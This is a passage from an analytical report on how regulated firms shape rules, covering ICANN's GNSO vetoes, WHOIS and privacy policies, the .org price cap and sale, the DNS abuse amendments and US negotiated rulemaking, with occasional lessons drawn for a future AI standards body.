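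Governments hold half the votes at the ILO but none on the GNSO council, and their officials may not serve as ICANN directors. They can join the Governmental Advisory Committee (GAC), which advises the board. If no committee member formally objects to the advice, the board needs 60 per cent of its votes, or ten of sixteen, to reject it, and must then look for a solution that both sides accept. If they find none, the board can still act against the advice after giving reasons. An objection from one government removes the 60 per cent requirement.

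Limits on what policy may cover also protect contracted parties. ICANN has no regulatory authority from any government, so it depends on contracts to enforce its rules. Its bylaws list the subjects on which policy may bind registries and registrars, mainly matters that need a common solution to keep the domain name system secure, stable and interoperable. The list includes accurate registration data and disputes over who may register a name, but not the prices that registries charge. ICANN also may not regulate what websites publish. However, ICANN can change companies' duties without going through the council by renegotiating their contracts, as it did over .org prices in 2019 and abusive domains in 2024.

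The contracted parties' veto over policy does not extend to the voting rules. The Empowered Community, a body in which the GNSO is one of several participants, can reject ordinary changes to the bylaws and must approve changes to the most protected ones. The GNSO can support a rejection only if a majority of both houses agrees, so contracted parties cannot use it to oppose a change to their seats if the users' house disagrees. They can withhold the GNSO's approval of a change to a protected bylaw, because that approval requires a supermajority, but the other participants also have a say. On the entrenchment test, this is a better design than a charter that lets firms block any amendment on their own.

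### Two policies that stalled after approval

For many years, anyone could use public directories known as WHOIS to look up who had registered a domain. For .com, the registry kept only technical details, and each registrar kept the names and addresses of its own customers. ICANN's "thick WHOIS" policy would have required registrars to pass the customer data to the registry. The council and the board approved the policy, but ICANN deferred its enforcement.

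The council could not have approved it without support from the contracted parties. Even the lowest threshold for approval is a majority of each house, so at least four members of the contracted parties' house must have voted for it, including at least three from registries or registrars. The main obstacle came later, when the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018. It requires a legal basis for processing personal data, including transferring it to another company.

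The GAC's *Registration Data Issues*, a briefing for governments ahead of an ICANN meeting in June 2026, reports that ICANN's staff concluded that ICANN could enforce the transfer only if the registry and registrar agreed that it had a legal basis and signed a data protection agreement. Privacy law was the reason for this condition, but the condition also let a company avoid the transfer by disputing its legality, which gave companies a veto that did not depend on their votes. A new policy replaced thick WHOIS in August 2025.

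The other stalled policy concerns privacy and proxy services, which register a domain under their own contact details to hide the customer's. A GNSO working group finished its recommendations in December 2015, and the council and board approved them in 2016. The recommendations would set standards for these services, including when they must reveal a customer's identity. Many leading registrars now provide such a service by default, so the policy would now affect far more domains than it would have in 2016.

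Registrars that sell privacy services have a commercial reason to prefer delay, but here too the council had approved the policy, and ICANN itself suspended the work. After the GDPR took effect, ICANN decided to finish its new rules on registration data before returning to privacy services, because the two overlapped. It also had to find staff for the project. In March 2023 governments advised the board to resume the work, and the board accepted the advice that May. ICANN called for volunteers a year later.

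The volunteers, who advise ICANN's staff on carrying out the policy, had to work out what recommendations made before the GDPR now required. In July 2025 they put questions to the GNSO council, which answered in November, about three and a half months later. That wait is the only part of the ten-year delay clearly attributable to the council.

In 2026 the volunteers were still discussing whether every provider should sign an agreement with ICANN, or whether ICANN should put the requirements in its contracts with registrars. Another option was to drop accreditation and have registrars impose the requirements on their customers. ICANN planned to publish a draft for comment by December 2026. The choice could matter a great deal to registrars, who can influence it through the volunteers' discussions without casting a vote.

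### An emergency rule, and a deadline for emergencies

ICANN needed new rules quickly when the GDPR took effect, because registrars that kept publishing customers' details risked breaking the law. In May 2018 the board issued a Temporary Specification that allowed registrars to hide most personal data. The board could do this without the approval of the Generic Names Supporting Organization (GNSO) Council, but only for a year. The GNSO used an expedited process to write a permanent policy and had sent its recommendations to the board by April 2019.

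The council finished its part in under a year, although an expedited policy needs a supermajority and therefore at least four contracted votes. Putting the policy into practice took far longer. An interim policy continued the emergency arrangements from May 2019, ICANN published the final policy in February 2024, and it took full effect in August 2025. ICANN's staff had to revise older policies that relied on public registration data, and they consulted a review team drawn from the groups involved. Governments were already asking for a realistic timetable in November 2019.

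The expiry date probably helped the council finish. An AI standards body could likewise let officials impose a temporary safety rule while members negotiate a permanent one. But registrars wanted ICANN's temporary rule because it reduced their legal risk. Developers who disliked a temporary testing rule might prefer to let it lapse, so the body would need the power to renew it without their votes.

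Privacy law does not fully explain the new rules. The GDPR protects people, not companies, so ICANN could have required registrars to distinguish between the two and publish more about companies. The working group that considered this chose not to require any change in registrars' practices. There were reasons for caution, since a company's record may name an employee and customers may misclassify themselves. But the council could not have adopted the requirement without four contracted votes, so the veto may have affected the content of the rule before anyone had to use it.

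The companies' role in carrying out policy mattered more in a dispute over urgent requests for hidden registration data. These are requests made when the data could help with an imminent threat to life or critical infrastructure, or of serious injury or child exploitation. In spring 2023 ICANN's staff proposed that companies answer within 24 hours, and governments supported the proposal. By August the text called for answers "generally within 24 hours" but allowed two extensions, for a total of up to three business days.

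It is unclear who asked for the extra time, though registries and registrars had the most obvious reason to want it. The GAC objected that the change called the public comment process into question. ICANN's security advisers found even 24 hours hard to reconcile with the rule's purpose, because people responding to a threat to life measure time in minutes. The board agreed that the deadline was unfit for purpose and separated it from the policy so that the rest could go ahead.

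The board thought it had to consult the GNSO council before reopening the recommendation to shorten the deadline, so in May 2024 it deferred governments' advice to act quickly. The council's authority slowed the decision, although its members did not vote down a shorter deadline. The governments, the board and the council agreed on a way forward in February 2025, and ICANN published the new deadline in May 2026. Companies must respond within 24 hours, or 72 in exceptional circumstances.

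Even this deadline was not yet in force in June 2026. It will apply only once ICANN has a way to verify that a request comes from the police, which a group including Interpol, Europol and the FBI has been working on since February 2025. The precaution is reasonable, since a stalker could impersonate a police officer to get someone's address. This part of the delay is technical and organisational.

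### The disclosure system and its pilot

Once registrars began hiding personal data, people with a legitimate need for it had to ask each registrar separately. In September 2020 the GNSO council approved eighteen recommendations for a central system to handle these requests. The supermajority rule applied, so contracted members must again have cast at least four of the votes in favor.

Cost was the main worry at first. The council itself asked to discuss with the board whether the system could cover its costs, and governments had their own objections. ICANN's staff spent about ten months assessing how to build the system. In April 2022, after seeing the assessment, the council asked the board to pause its decision while ICANN tried something simpler. The result was the Registration Data Request Service, a pilot that opened in November 2023. It passes requests to registrars, which decide whether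 to disclose the data.

According to GNSO's *RDRS Standing Committee Findings Report* (2025), one of the pilot's main purposes was to measure demand for such a system. By ICANN's count, users opened more than 13,000 accounts in two years but submitted only about 3,600 requests, or 150 a month. At least 9,400 accounts therefore never submitted a request. This might suggest that the full system would waste money.

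But registrars did not have to take part, and a request service is of little use if the relevant registrar is missing. *RDRS may not be dead* (Murphy, 2025), a trade press article, reported that some large registrars had recently left. The GAC complained in June 2025 that their departure had reduced use of the service. Companies that disliked the system could therefore weaken the evidence for it by staying away. A voluntary pilot of an AI testing standard would have the same flaw if the developers with the most to hide declined to join.

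The departures are also weak evidence against the claim that firms follow rules more willingly when they have voted on them. Contracted members had voted for a disclosure system in 2020, yet some registrars stopped using the simpler, voluntary pilot. The evidence is weak because the pilot differed from the system they had approved, and the registrars that left may never have supported either. The departures do suggest that an industry's vote in favour cannot replace an obligation on each company.

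In March 2026 the board declined to adopt the eighteen recommendations. It was not overruling the industry, since a GNSO committee had recommended rejecting them as a package so that the council could revise them, and ICANN described the decision as following the council's advice. Nor had the industry defeated the users, because business users also had doubts about the original design. The group that represents them in the GNSO supported a standard way to request data but wanted to rethink the centralised approach (BC, 2025).

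*GNSO Expedited Policy Development Process (EPDP) Phase 2 Final Report* (Sinha, 2026), a letter from the board's chair to the council, sets out what the board expects from the revision. The board wants every registrar to take part and to answer authenticated urgent requests by an agreed deadline. The board also wants the system to verify police requests and cover domains registered through a registrar's own privacy service.

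Mandatory participation is likely to be the hardest of these to agree on. OpenSRS, a wholesale provider of domain names, argues in a post that any long-term system should remain voluntary and that the people requesting data should pay for it. Otherwise the money would come from fees that registries and registrars pay to ICANN, and ultimately from people who register domains. The point about cost is fair, but it does not justify letting a registrar opt out of a system that requesters pay for.

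The GNSO Council has given a team until February 2027 to propose revisions. The team can include two members each from the registries and registrars, three from commercial groups, three non-commercial members and one from the GAC, along with any interested council members. The team is supposed to aim for full consensus, but the council makes the final decision and cannot adopt mandatory participation if four contracted members oppose it. The pilot ended in November 2025, and the board has extended the request service only until late 2027, so a deadlock could leave people who need the data with no central system.

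Non-commercial members might also oppose the revised system, since they often defend registrants' privacy. All six of them could block it with the help of two contracted members. If the vote failed with only two or three votes against from the contracted house, privacy advocates would be as responsible for the result as the industry.

The GAC has said it would support other routes, including contract amendments, if the GNSO cannot deliver. It has also suggested contract amendments to address the accuracy of registration data. Registrars currently have 15 days to check a new customer's contact details, long enough for a fraudster to use a domain and abandon it. Governments want registrars to do this before the domain starts working. A GNSO team began examining accuracy in October 2021, but the council later paused the work for several years. One difficulty was that ICANN was unsure whether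 European law allowed it to inspect the hidden data.

### What participants think of ICANN

Researchers have studied how people at ICANN judge the organisation more than how often each group wins there. For *Inequality and legitimacy in global governance* (2022), the political scientists Jongen and Scholte interviewed 467 regular participants: all 30 people who served on the board from 2015 to 2018, 132 staff and 305 people from the groups that take part in ICANN's work. Regular participants were those who had attended at least three of nine main meetings between October 2015 and June 2018. About half of those invited agreed to an interview.

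Survey respondents rated inequalities of influence at ICANN from 0 (none) to 3 (greatest). The average ratings were 2.21 for language, 2.18 for the gap between richer and poorer regions, and between 1.13 and 1.36 for ethnicity, age and gender. Almost half of respondents gave language the maximum score. One respondent in four was a white man over 40 from the Global North with advanced English, while only five of the 467 were on the disadvantaged side of all five divides.

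People in disadvantaged groups often saw more inequality or found it more troubling. For example, when asked how much of a problem regional inequality was, on a scale from 0 to 4, participants from the Global South rated it 2.38, compared with 1.94 for those from the Global North. But concern about inequality was mostly unrelated to confidence in ICANN, except in the case of regional inequality. Jongen and Scholte suggest that participants care more about other things, such as accountability and whether ICANN solves problems.

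An earlier article by Jongen and Scholte (2021), *Legitimacy in multistakeholder global governance at ICANN*, used two surveys to compare confidence in ICANN with confidence in other global bodies. Confidence in ICANN was often as high as in the others, and sometimes higher. Average confidence was also similar across the sectors that take part in ICANN, which counts against the idea that users see it as a front for the industry.

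These results are weaker evidence about the contracted parties' veto than they might seem. None of the five scales in the 2022 study compares companies with users. More than a third of its respondents were ICANN's own staff or directors, and its sample left out anyone who had attended one or two meetings and given up. Jongen and Scholte acknowledge that such people might have reported greater inequality. People can also have confidence in an organisation even when one group wins most of the arguments, particularly if they accept that the group has to carry out the rules.

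Counting how often registries and registrars lose council votes would not settle the matter either, because they can block any binding policy by voting together. A better test would compare what users and governments asked for at the start of each policy process with what the working group sent to the council.

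## ICANN contract changes: .org prices in 2019 and abuse duties in 2024

ICANN settled both the pricing of .org names and the duty to act on phishing sites in its contracts with registries and registrars, not through the GNSO council. Users and governments have no vote on those contracts. In 2019 ICANN staff removed the limit on .org price rises without any vote, which shows how much a registry can gain without voting. In 2023 registries and registrars voted by large margins to accept a new duty to act against abusive domains.

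### How .org lost its price cap

Public Interest Registry (PIR), a non-profit that belongs to the Internet Society, runs .org, the usual domain ending for charities and campaign groups. It charges registrars a yearly fee for each name. PIR's 2013 contract with ICANN capped the fee at $8.25 for that year and let it rise by up to 10 per cent a year after that. The contracts for .info and .biz had the same terms, and all three expired in June 2019.

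ICANN already used a standard contract without a price cap for more than 1,200 newer domain endings. Hendrix, Kim and Siefarth (2022), the arbitrators in a later challenge, reconstruct in their *Final Declaration of the Independent Review Process Panel* how the older endings moved to the same contract. ICANN's staff negotiated the renewals mostly by telephone, starting in May 2018. Staff notes from December 2018 record that the three operators wanted the standard contract "without price caps". Staff briefed the board at a closed workshop in January 2019, and in February a staff member told the operator of .biz that staff had received the "all clear" to leave the caps out. ICANN asked for public comments only after that.

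The Internet Commerce Association, which represents domain investors, counted more than 3,300 comments on the .org renewal and found that 98.1 per cent opposed its terms. In a post on CircleID (2020), it complained that ICANN staff's analysis of comments on the price cap left out these views and repeated the staff's original reasons. Many commenters used the association's online template, so the count overstates how many people had thought about the question. The association's members also profit from low fees. But non-profits, international organisations and government agencies also commented on the three renewals, and almost all commenters objected.

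Kevin Ohashi, who runs the technical review site Review Signal, looked into the two per cent who supported the change. According to Domain Name Wire, those he could trace stood to benefit from it, for example as lobbyists for registries or members of Internet Society chapters.

The registries therefore got what they wanted without a vote, because they had a seat in a two-party negotiation, which was almost as useful. The council could not have capped registry prices, since its binding policies are not allowed to cover them. Registrars, who pay the fees and hold three council votes, had no more say than the charities did.

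This does not prove capture, because ICANN had its own reasons for wanting uniform contracts. A board member testified that ICANN had hoped to move the older domain endings to the standard contract in 2013, but the registries had declined. ICANN also argued that competition from the newer endings would hold prices down. However, the economic study behind its policy for the newer endings had partly assumed that the older ones would keep their price caps.

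The evidence that the procedure mattered is stronger. ICANN's board had tried once before to remove price controls from older domain endings, and it restored them after a public outcry. The public objected again in 2019, but ICANN had already signed the new contracts by the time the board first formally ruled on the matter. That was in November, when it rejected a registrar's request to reconsider them.

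### The attempted sale of the .org registry

In May 2019 PIR's chief executive promised not to raise prices "exorbitantly". Six months later the Internet Society agreed to sell PIR to Ethos Capital, a private equity firm, for $1.13 billion. According to ICANN's *Approved Board Resolutions* (2020), PIR would become a for-profit company and take on a $360 million loan, which the board thought would benefit the Internet Society and the investors, not .org's users.

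PIR had about 10.5 million names and nearly $95 million in revenue in 2018. If no customers left, each extra dollar on the yearly fee would bring in about $10.5 million a year, and the new contract did not limit fee increases. Removing the cap mattered much more once an indebted company was about to take over .org, though it may have looked harmless while a non-profit ran the domain.

PIR needed ICANN's consent to be sold, and ICANN could not withhold it unreasonably. The board held about 30 briefings on the sale, received more than 30 letters and opened a public forum. PIR offered to write commitments to .org users into its contract. On 15 April 2020 California's attorney general, who supervises ICANN because it is a Californian non-profit, urged it to reject the sale and said he would take "whatever action necessary" to protect the non-profit community. The next day ICANN and PIR extended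 the decision deadline from 20 April to 4 May, and on 30 April the board refused consent.

The directors cited the debt, the loss of PIR's non-profit status and doubts about a new council meant to represent .org users. Ethos called the refusal "a dangerous precedent", as Murphy (2020) reports in *"Dangerous precedent" as ICANN rejects $1.13 billion .org buyout*.

The board might have refused even without the attorney general's letter, because its objections to the debt and the change of status did not depend on the letter. But the letter came from an official with legal authority over ICANN, which none of the commenters on the price cap had. The registry's influence over its contract in 2019 had faced no such check. An AI standards body in which developers vote, or bargain in private, would need a similar outside check.

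### A panel that could only recommend

Namecheap, a large registrar, challenged the removal of the price caps in February 2020 through ICANN's independent review process, in which outside arbitrators decide whether ICANN has broken its own rules. In December 2022 the arbitrators, Hendrix and colleagues, ruled that it had. ICANN had kept almost no record of its deliberations and had not answered some of the main objections in the comments. Its staff had also made a policy decision that belonged to the board. The arbitrators noted that the board had formally approved earlier contract renewals for older domain endings, and ICANN could not cite an exception.

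The panel rejected Namecheap's claim of discrimination and took no position on whether the price caps should return. ICANN's bylaws let the panel declare a violation but only recommend a remedy, so the ten-year contracts stayed in force. The panel suggested that the board hire an economist to study whether .org and .info had enough market power to justify price controls.

ICANN hired Gregory Leonard, who concluded that neither .org nor .info had "substantial and durable market power". ICANN (2024) summarises his argument, which relied partly on the fact that since 2019 PIR had not raised the .org price and the .info price had risen by no more than the old cap would have allowed. Namecheap replied that he had not estimated how customers respond to prices, and that the operators were probably waiting for the dispute to end before raising prices.

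Domain Name Wire's *ICANN publishes economic analysis about price controls in .org and .info* (2024) makes a different criticism, that Leonard neglected customers who already have a domain name. A new charity can choose among hundreds of endings, but an established one would have to change its email addresses, its printed material and every link to its website, so it would pay a much higher fee before moving. The standard contract offers some protection, because registries must announce price rises, charge uniform renewal prices and let customers renew for up to ten years at the old price before a rise takes effect. Once that period ends, a charity must still either pay the higher fee or move.

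Prices so far partly support both sides. In *Namecheap loses attempt to bring back .org price caps*, Murphy (2025) reports that .org still cost the same as in 2019, while .info had risen from $10.84 to $19. Six increases of 10 per cent, the most the cap would have allowed, would have taken .info to $19.20. The cap would therefore have made almost no difference to either price by 2025, but .info's operator had raised its price by nearly that maximum.

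The board eventually decided to keep the contracts as they were. In February 2025 a California court confirmed the panel's findings, but that summer it declined to order ICANN to hold price talks because ICANN had considered the recommendations. Namecheap later dropped a second challenge, according to Coordination Center for TLD .RU's *Namecheap drops ICANN litigation*. No price cap had returned by 31 July 2026, BTW Media reports.

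Sophia Bekele argues in CircleID's *The IRP Docket Speaks Louder Than Theory* that ICANN is a bad model for governing AI, citing Namecheap as a claimant that won and got no meaningful remedy. Bekele has her own grievance against ICANN, which lost a case to her company over the .africa ending, and Namecheap did get the board to examine the question properly, though five years late. Still, a right of appeal does little good if the disputed decision stays in force during the appeal. If the staff of an AI body weakened a testing rule in private talks with a developer, a review panel should be able to suspend the change until the body had voted on it.

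### A vote among the companies bound

The abuse rules came about differently, since ICANN's contracts let registries and registrars vote on changes that apply to all of them. ICANN defines "DNS abuse" as malware, phishing, botnets (networks of hijacked computers), pharming (redirecting users to fake sites), and spam that spreads any of these.

The old contract required registrars to "investigate and respond appropriately" to reports of abuse. *Registries and registrars vote 'Yes' to new DNS abuse rules* (Murphy, 2023) calls this vague and barely enforceable. A registrar could look into a report, do nothing about the domain, and argue that it had complied. Under the new text, a registrar with "actionable evidence" that a customer is using a domain for abuse must promptly act to stop or disrupt it. Registries can meet their easier duty by passing the evidence to the registrar that sold the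 name.

The two industries voted separately between 9 October and 8 December 2023. ICANN's *Voting Process* (2023) explains the thresholds, and ICANN's *Approved Resolutions* (2024) gives the results. The percentages for registries in the last column are calculated from the totals.

| Who voted, and how ICANN counted | Needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Registries, weighted by the fees they paid ICANN the year before | Two-thirds ($25.3 million) | $30.5 million (81%) |
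| Registries, one vote per contract | More than half (567) | 864 (76%) |
| Registrars, weighted by domain names managed | 90% | 94.01% |

ICANN counted abstentions and uncast votes as no votes, so the companies in favour had to persuade busy or indifferent firms to vote. They passed every threshold by 7 November, a month before voting closed. ICANN's board approved the amendments in January 2024, and they took effect on 5 April, about seventeen months after the companies first proposed talks.

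Registrars managing just over a tenth of the total domain names could have defeated their amendment. ICANN spread the voting weights more evenly, which, Murphy notes, made the large registrar GoDaddy slightly less powerful. Weighting by names still favours big companies. EuroDNS's *ICANN's fight against DNS abuse*, a registrar's account of the negotiations, describes the threshold as 90 per cent of the 2,656 accredited registrars. If that had been the rule, any 266 of them could have blocked the amendment, however few names they managed.

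This was the right choice if the careless registrars were mostly small. It would be risky for frontier AI, which has so few developers that each leading one might hold more than a tenth of the voting weight, enough for a veto on its own.

ICANN also published which companies had voted but not how they voted, so the public cannot tell whether a registrar with a bad record on phishing opposed the rule. At the ILO, by contrast, every delegate's vote on a convention is public. Secrecy may have helped firms vote against other firms' wishes, but it makes them harder to hold to account.

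### Why they voted to bind themselves

Governments and ICANN's review teams had been demanding more action on abuse for years, and a GNSO team had recommended contract talks. In November 2022, registries and registrars themselves proposed the talks. Their proposal excluded website content, access to registration data, and any requirement for either industry to pass duties on to others. ICANN accepted these limits before negotiations began.

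This is the clearest sign of how the firms' power shaped the rule's content. Governments and users could comment on the draft, and 36 groups and individuals did, but the companies and ICANN had already decided what the talks would cover. The excluded subjects might have come up in an open policy process, although contracted members of the council could have vetoed the result there too.

The threat of legislation probably added to the pressure. A government that can't get what it wants from ICANN can pass a law instead, and a registrar with customers in fifty countries would much prefer one flexible contract clause to fifty national laws. This is an inference from the firms' position, and it is hard to say how much any particular law affected the vote.

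Companies that already dealt with abuse also had a commercial reason to vote yes. They paid staff to read reports and suspend domains, while careless registrars saved that money and kept fraudsters as customers. A common duty forces careless registrars to spend more. EuroDNS said the amendment would "raise the bar for bad actors" and allow ICANN's compliance staff to intervene. Stigler's followers warn about companies raising their rivals' costs in this way, but here the public gains as long as the money is spent on dealing with fraud and not on needless paperwork.

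In *How to stop worrying and learn to love the YES Vote*, Hardy, who wrote for the industry firm iQ, reports that some registries and registrars feared the cost of the amendments or a gradual widening of the rules. Some wrongly believed that the amendments covered website content. ICANN held a webinar and public sessions to explain the amendments, and a GoDaddy vice-president joined a discussion of how companies planned to comply, according to CircleID's *Mitigating DNS Abuse and Safeguarding the Internet* (2023). The limits the firms had set in advance presumably made it easier to reassure the doubters.

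### What the new duty changed

Some commenters thought the amendments were too weak. The text does not specify what a company must do about an abusive domain, or within how many hours. A registrar that already suspended phishing domains could go on as before. This and the limits the companies set on the talks support the criticism that the companies agreed to little more than the better firms were already doing.

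ICANN's defence of the flexible wording is reasonable up to a point. Suppose criminals break into a bakery's website and hide a fake bank login page on it. Suspending the domain would stop the fraud but also cut off the bakery's email and orders, so it might be better to have the owner or web host remove the page. But if a fraudster registered the domain to commit fraud, the registrar should suspend it at once. The negotiators discussed fixed requirements and decided that such rules could lead to disproportionate action in cases like the bakery's and delay in urgent ones.

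But a rule could set a deadline for domains registered to commit fraud and leave more discretion for hacked ones. ICANN later set a deadline of this kind for urgent data requests. The word "promptly" leaves a registrar more room to argue than a deadline would, although ICANN has published an advisory with examples of evidence and suitable responses.

The stronger reply to the critics is that a standard based on good practice can still change the behaviour of companies that fall below it. CENTR's *ICANN78 DNS abuse discussions take front stage*, a report by the association of Europe's country-code registries, describes the change as a move from confirming receipt of a complaint to acting on it. The new wording also gave ICANN a breach it could prove. If a registrar has a working link to a fake bank page and leaves the domain alone for weeks, ICANN no longer has to argue about whether the registrar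 "responded appropriately".

ICANN used the power in the first six months, from April to October 2024. Its compliance staff opened 192 investigations, ICANN reports, and sent formal breach notices to one registry and one registrar. ICANN may have sent so few notices because most companies corrected the problem once contacted, or because it was reluctant to escalate. Either way, the investigations are evidence that some companies were not already doing what the duty required.

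These figures measure ICANN's activity and don't show whether phishing fell. The DNS Abuse Institute, which PIR founded, wanted to track both the rate of abuse and the effect on the industry. Total abuse is an awkward measure because criminals can move to country-code endings, which ICANN's contracts do not cover, or break into existing sites instead of registering new ones. How quickly registrars respond to reports would be a more direct test. The most informative comparison would be between registrars that were slow before April 2024 and those that were already quick. If the critics are right about the good firms, only the slow ones should have improved.

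By late 2024 ICANN had begun to gather better evidence on abuse. Weinstein, the ICANN vice-president responsible for its contracts with registries and registrars, cited a measurement tool called Domain Metrica and a research project called INFERMAL. He left further rules to the ICANN community. Governments had asked for this policy work from the start, and supported the amendments on the understanding that it would follow.

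How far that work can go again depends on the companies. Stricter contract duties would normally need another vote with the same thresholds, so registrars with just over a tenth of the weighted names could block a change from "promptly" to a deadline in hours. A council policy avoids the 90 per cent threshold but still needs four contracted votes. The companies quickly agreed to a minimum that ICANN can enforce, but they can still block a stricter one.

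## US negotiated rulemaking and the international drug guidelines: firms negotiate and officials decide

Unlike ICANN, two other systems let firms negotiate the text of a rule but leave its adoption to officials. In American negotiated rulemaking, a federal agency meets with the firms it regulates and other affected groups to draft a rule that all of them can accept. In the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), drug regulators and pharmaceutical industry associations write technical guidelines for medicines together.

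### A veto over the draft but not over the rule

An American agency normally publishes a proposed rule, collects written comments and then issues a final version. In 1982 the lawyer Philip Harter argued that for some rules, though not most, the main interest groups would all do better to negotiate face to face (*In Memory of Phil Harter*, 2024). The Federal Aviation Administration was the first agency to try this, in 1983, on rest times for airline pilots. Congress passed a statute for the procedure in 1990.

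The Congressional Research Service's *Negotiated Rulemaking* (2006) describes the process. The agency announces the subject and the proposed members of a committee, which normally has no more than 25 seats, including at least one for the agency. The committee must agree unanimously unless it chooses a looser standard. The agency can then publish the agreed text as its proposal, and the usual comment period follows. But the agency can also change or drop the text, and members can oppose a rule they helped write.

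Each firm on the committee can therefore veto the draft but not the rule. If a firm blocks the draft, the agency can write the rule alone, whereas contracted parties that block a policy at ICANN just keep their existing duties. Suppose the draft would cost a company $10 million a year and the agency's own rule would probably cost it $15 million. The company does better to accept the draft, but if it could veto the rule as well, it would reject the draft and pay nothing.

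This works only if the company expects the agency to act. One of the Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA's) criteria for choosing rules to negotiate was a deadline from Congress or a court, or something else that would force it to publish a rule soon.

A dispute over haze at the Grand Canyon, described in *Assessing Consensus* (Coglianese, 1997), shows how an official proposal can help negotiators, although the EPA handled it outside the formal procedure. In 1991 the EPA proposed that a coal-fired power plant cut its sulphur emissions by 70 per cent, averaged over thirty days, at an estimated cost of $2 billion. Environmental groups wanted 90 per cent, averaged over three hours. Neither side liked the proposal, and after two months of talks they agreed on 90 per cent averaged over a year. The environmental groups got a deeper cut, and the plant's owners could make up for a bad month with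 a good one. The EPA adopted the agreement. Irrigation districts that bought the plant's electricity had not taken part in the talks. They sued, but the court upheld the rule.

The agency can also issue a rule when talks fail. One party walked out of the negotiations on protecting farmworkers from pesticides, and the EPA still issued a rule, though almost seven years after announcing the talks.

### Whether negotiation saves time and lawsuits

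Advocates promised that negotiated rules would be finished sooner and challenged in court less often. To test this, Coglianese identified the 67 negotiated rulemakings that federal agencies had announced by the end of 1996. Agencies had finished 35 and abandoned 13, and 19 were still pending. The 35 made up less than 0.1 per cent of all final rules since 1983.

The EPA had finished twelve negotiated rules, more than any other agency, in an average of 1,013 days. An earlier study by Kerwin and Furlong had found an average of 1,108 days for substantial EPA rules in general and 778 for the four negotiated rules in its sample. Counting all twelve therefore reduced the apparent saving from eleven months to about three. Even that may be too high, because Coglianese started counting when the EPA publicly announced the talks, while Kerwin and Furlong started when a rule entered the agency's internal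 tracking system. For the same four rules, his method gave an average more than four months shorter than theirs.

Officials and scholars had long repeated the claim that 80 per cent of EPA rules were challenged in court. Coglianese traced the figure to speeches by William Ruckelshaus, a former head of the agency, and found no analysis behind it. His own counts from court and agency records were much lower.

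| EPA rules | Share challenged in court |
|---|---|
| All rules, 1987 to 1991 | 26% |
| Significant rules under two major statutes, 1980 to 1991 | 35% (77 of 220) |
| The costliest ("major") rules under those statutes, 1983 to 1991 | 57% |
| All negotiated rules | 50% (6 of 12) |
| Major negotiated rules | 75% (3 of 4) |

Twelve rules are too few to show that negotiation causes lawsuits. If each had a 35 per cent chance of being challenged, six or more of the twelve would be challenged about one time in five. But the numbers count against the claim that negotiation prevents most lawsuits. A Clinton administration review had put the rate of challenges to negotiated rules at 20 per cent, and at that rate six or more of the twelve would be challenged only about one time in fifty.

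Some of the firms that sued had taken part in the talks. An asbestos industry association signed the committee's limited agreement on asbestos in schools, then unsuccessfully challenged the rule. The American Petroleum Institute helped negotiate a rule on cleaner petrol, then went to court over a provision to publish data on individual refiners. So a firm that agrees to a draft may still challenge the final rule.

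Others sued because the negotiators had left them out. In talks on wood furniture coatings, environmental groups worried that furniture makers would switch to other hazardous chemicals. The committee agreed to list as "of potential concern" some chemicals that the industry did not use. The listing probably had little effect on the furniture makers, but three chemical industry associations that had no seat on the committee challenged it.

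*Regulatory Negotiation and the Legitimacy Benefit* (Freeman and Langbein, 2000) summarises Harter's reply rejecting Coglianese's findings. Harter argued that Coglianese had used the wrong start and end dates and had counted an abandoned negotiation as completed. After adjusting for these points, he estimated that negotiation saved about 32 per cent of the time, or roughly a year on a three-year rule. He also argued that none of the rules challenged in court reflected the text the participants had agreed on.

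The objection about dates has some force, because an agency can finish its talks quickly and then delay the rule for unrelated reasons. For example, Congress amended the Clean Air Act while the EPA was working on a negotiated rule about leaks from chemical equipment, and the agency folded the agreement into a much larger rule. Coglianese had already tested this case by counting that rule as finished at the committee's last announced meeting. The EPA's three major negotiated air rules still took 763 days on average, against 648 for the major air rules in Kerwin and Furlong's sample. That comparison rests on a handful of rules, so it shows only that this one delay does not explain the missing time savings.

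Harter's point about lawsuits is weaker. The furniture committee had agreed to the list of chemicals that the outside associations challenged. And when an agency does depart from an agreement, the negotiation may make a lawsuit more likely, because a firm that made concessions to get the agreement feels cheated as well as burdened by the rule.

Negotiated and ordinary rules may also have differed from the start. Agencies are supposed to choose rules for negotiation that affect few parties and raise no conflict over fundamental values, and the EPA kept its broadest programmes out of negotiation. Coglianese concludes that any selection bias favoured negotiation. Participants in negotiated rules described more issues, and more sides to each issue, than participants in ordinary ones, which is some evidence of the opposite bias. However, they may have learned more about the disputes during the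 negotiations. In *Assessing the Advocacy of Negotiated Rulemaking* (2001), Coglianese replied to Harter and stood by his own results. The case that negotiation saves much time or litigation looks weak.

### What the participants thought of it

The better evidence for negotiation comes from Neil Kerwin and Laura Langbein, who interviewed more than 100 participants in eight negotiated EPA rules, and later about 50 participants in six ordinary rules matched for subject, complexity and depth of disagreement. Participants in the negotiated rules were more satisfied with the process and the result. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for the type of rule, the participant's affiliation and how much their organisation stood to gain.

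About 62 per cent of participants in negotiated rulemaking also said they had gained technical information, a better grasp of the issue or knowledge of other parties' positions, compared with 17 per cent in ordinary rulemaking. Their most common source was one another, well ahead of the EPA.

This supports the argument that firms should take part in the talks, but it does not show that taking part made them fully candid. Participants often reported that they never got information they needed during the talks, and nearly a third of their explanations were that somebody had it and did not share it. These firms could veto the draft, so a veto does not seem to guarantee disclosure.

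Satisfaction is also a poor measure of a rule's quality, because the people giving the ratings had helped to write it. Freeman and Langbein, who recommend more use of negotiation, concede that the interviews do not show whether the rules were objectively better. The sample probably also makes the procedure look better than it is. Seven of the eight negotiations had ended in agreement, and the researchers dropped the troubled farmworker talks because they had difficulty finding people to interview.

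The results on influence are mixed. Similar shares of participants thought somebody had disproportionate influence over negotiated rules (48 per cent) and ordinary ones (44 per cent). But 41 per cent of environmental representatives in the negotiations thought they had little or no effect on the proposed rule, compared with 8 per cent of general business representatives. Large companies spent an average of $432,000 on research for the talks, while state governments spent an average of $2,260, but the sample was too small for the differences in spending to be statistically significant.

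Freeman and Langbein thought that negotiation did not make such inequalities worse. But two years later, in *Responsive bureaus, equity, and regulatory negotiation*, Langbein (2002) found inequality in both procedures and concluded that the outcomes of negotiated rules may be more unequal. A seat and a veto are less useful to a group that can't afford its own experts. The EPA paid some participants or funded their research, and an AI body could do the same for civil society groups.

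### How the ICH makes a drug guideline

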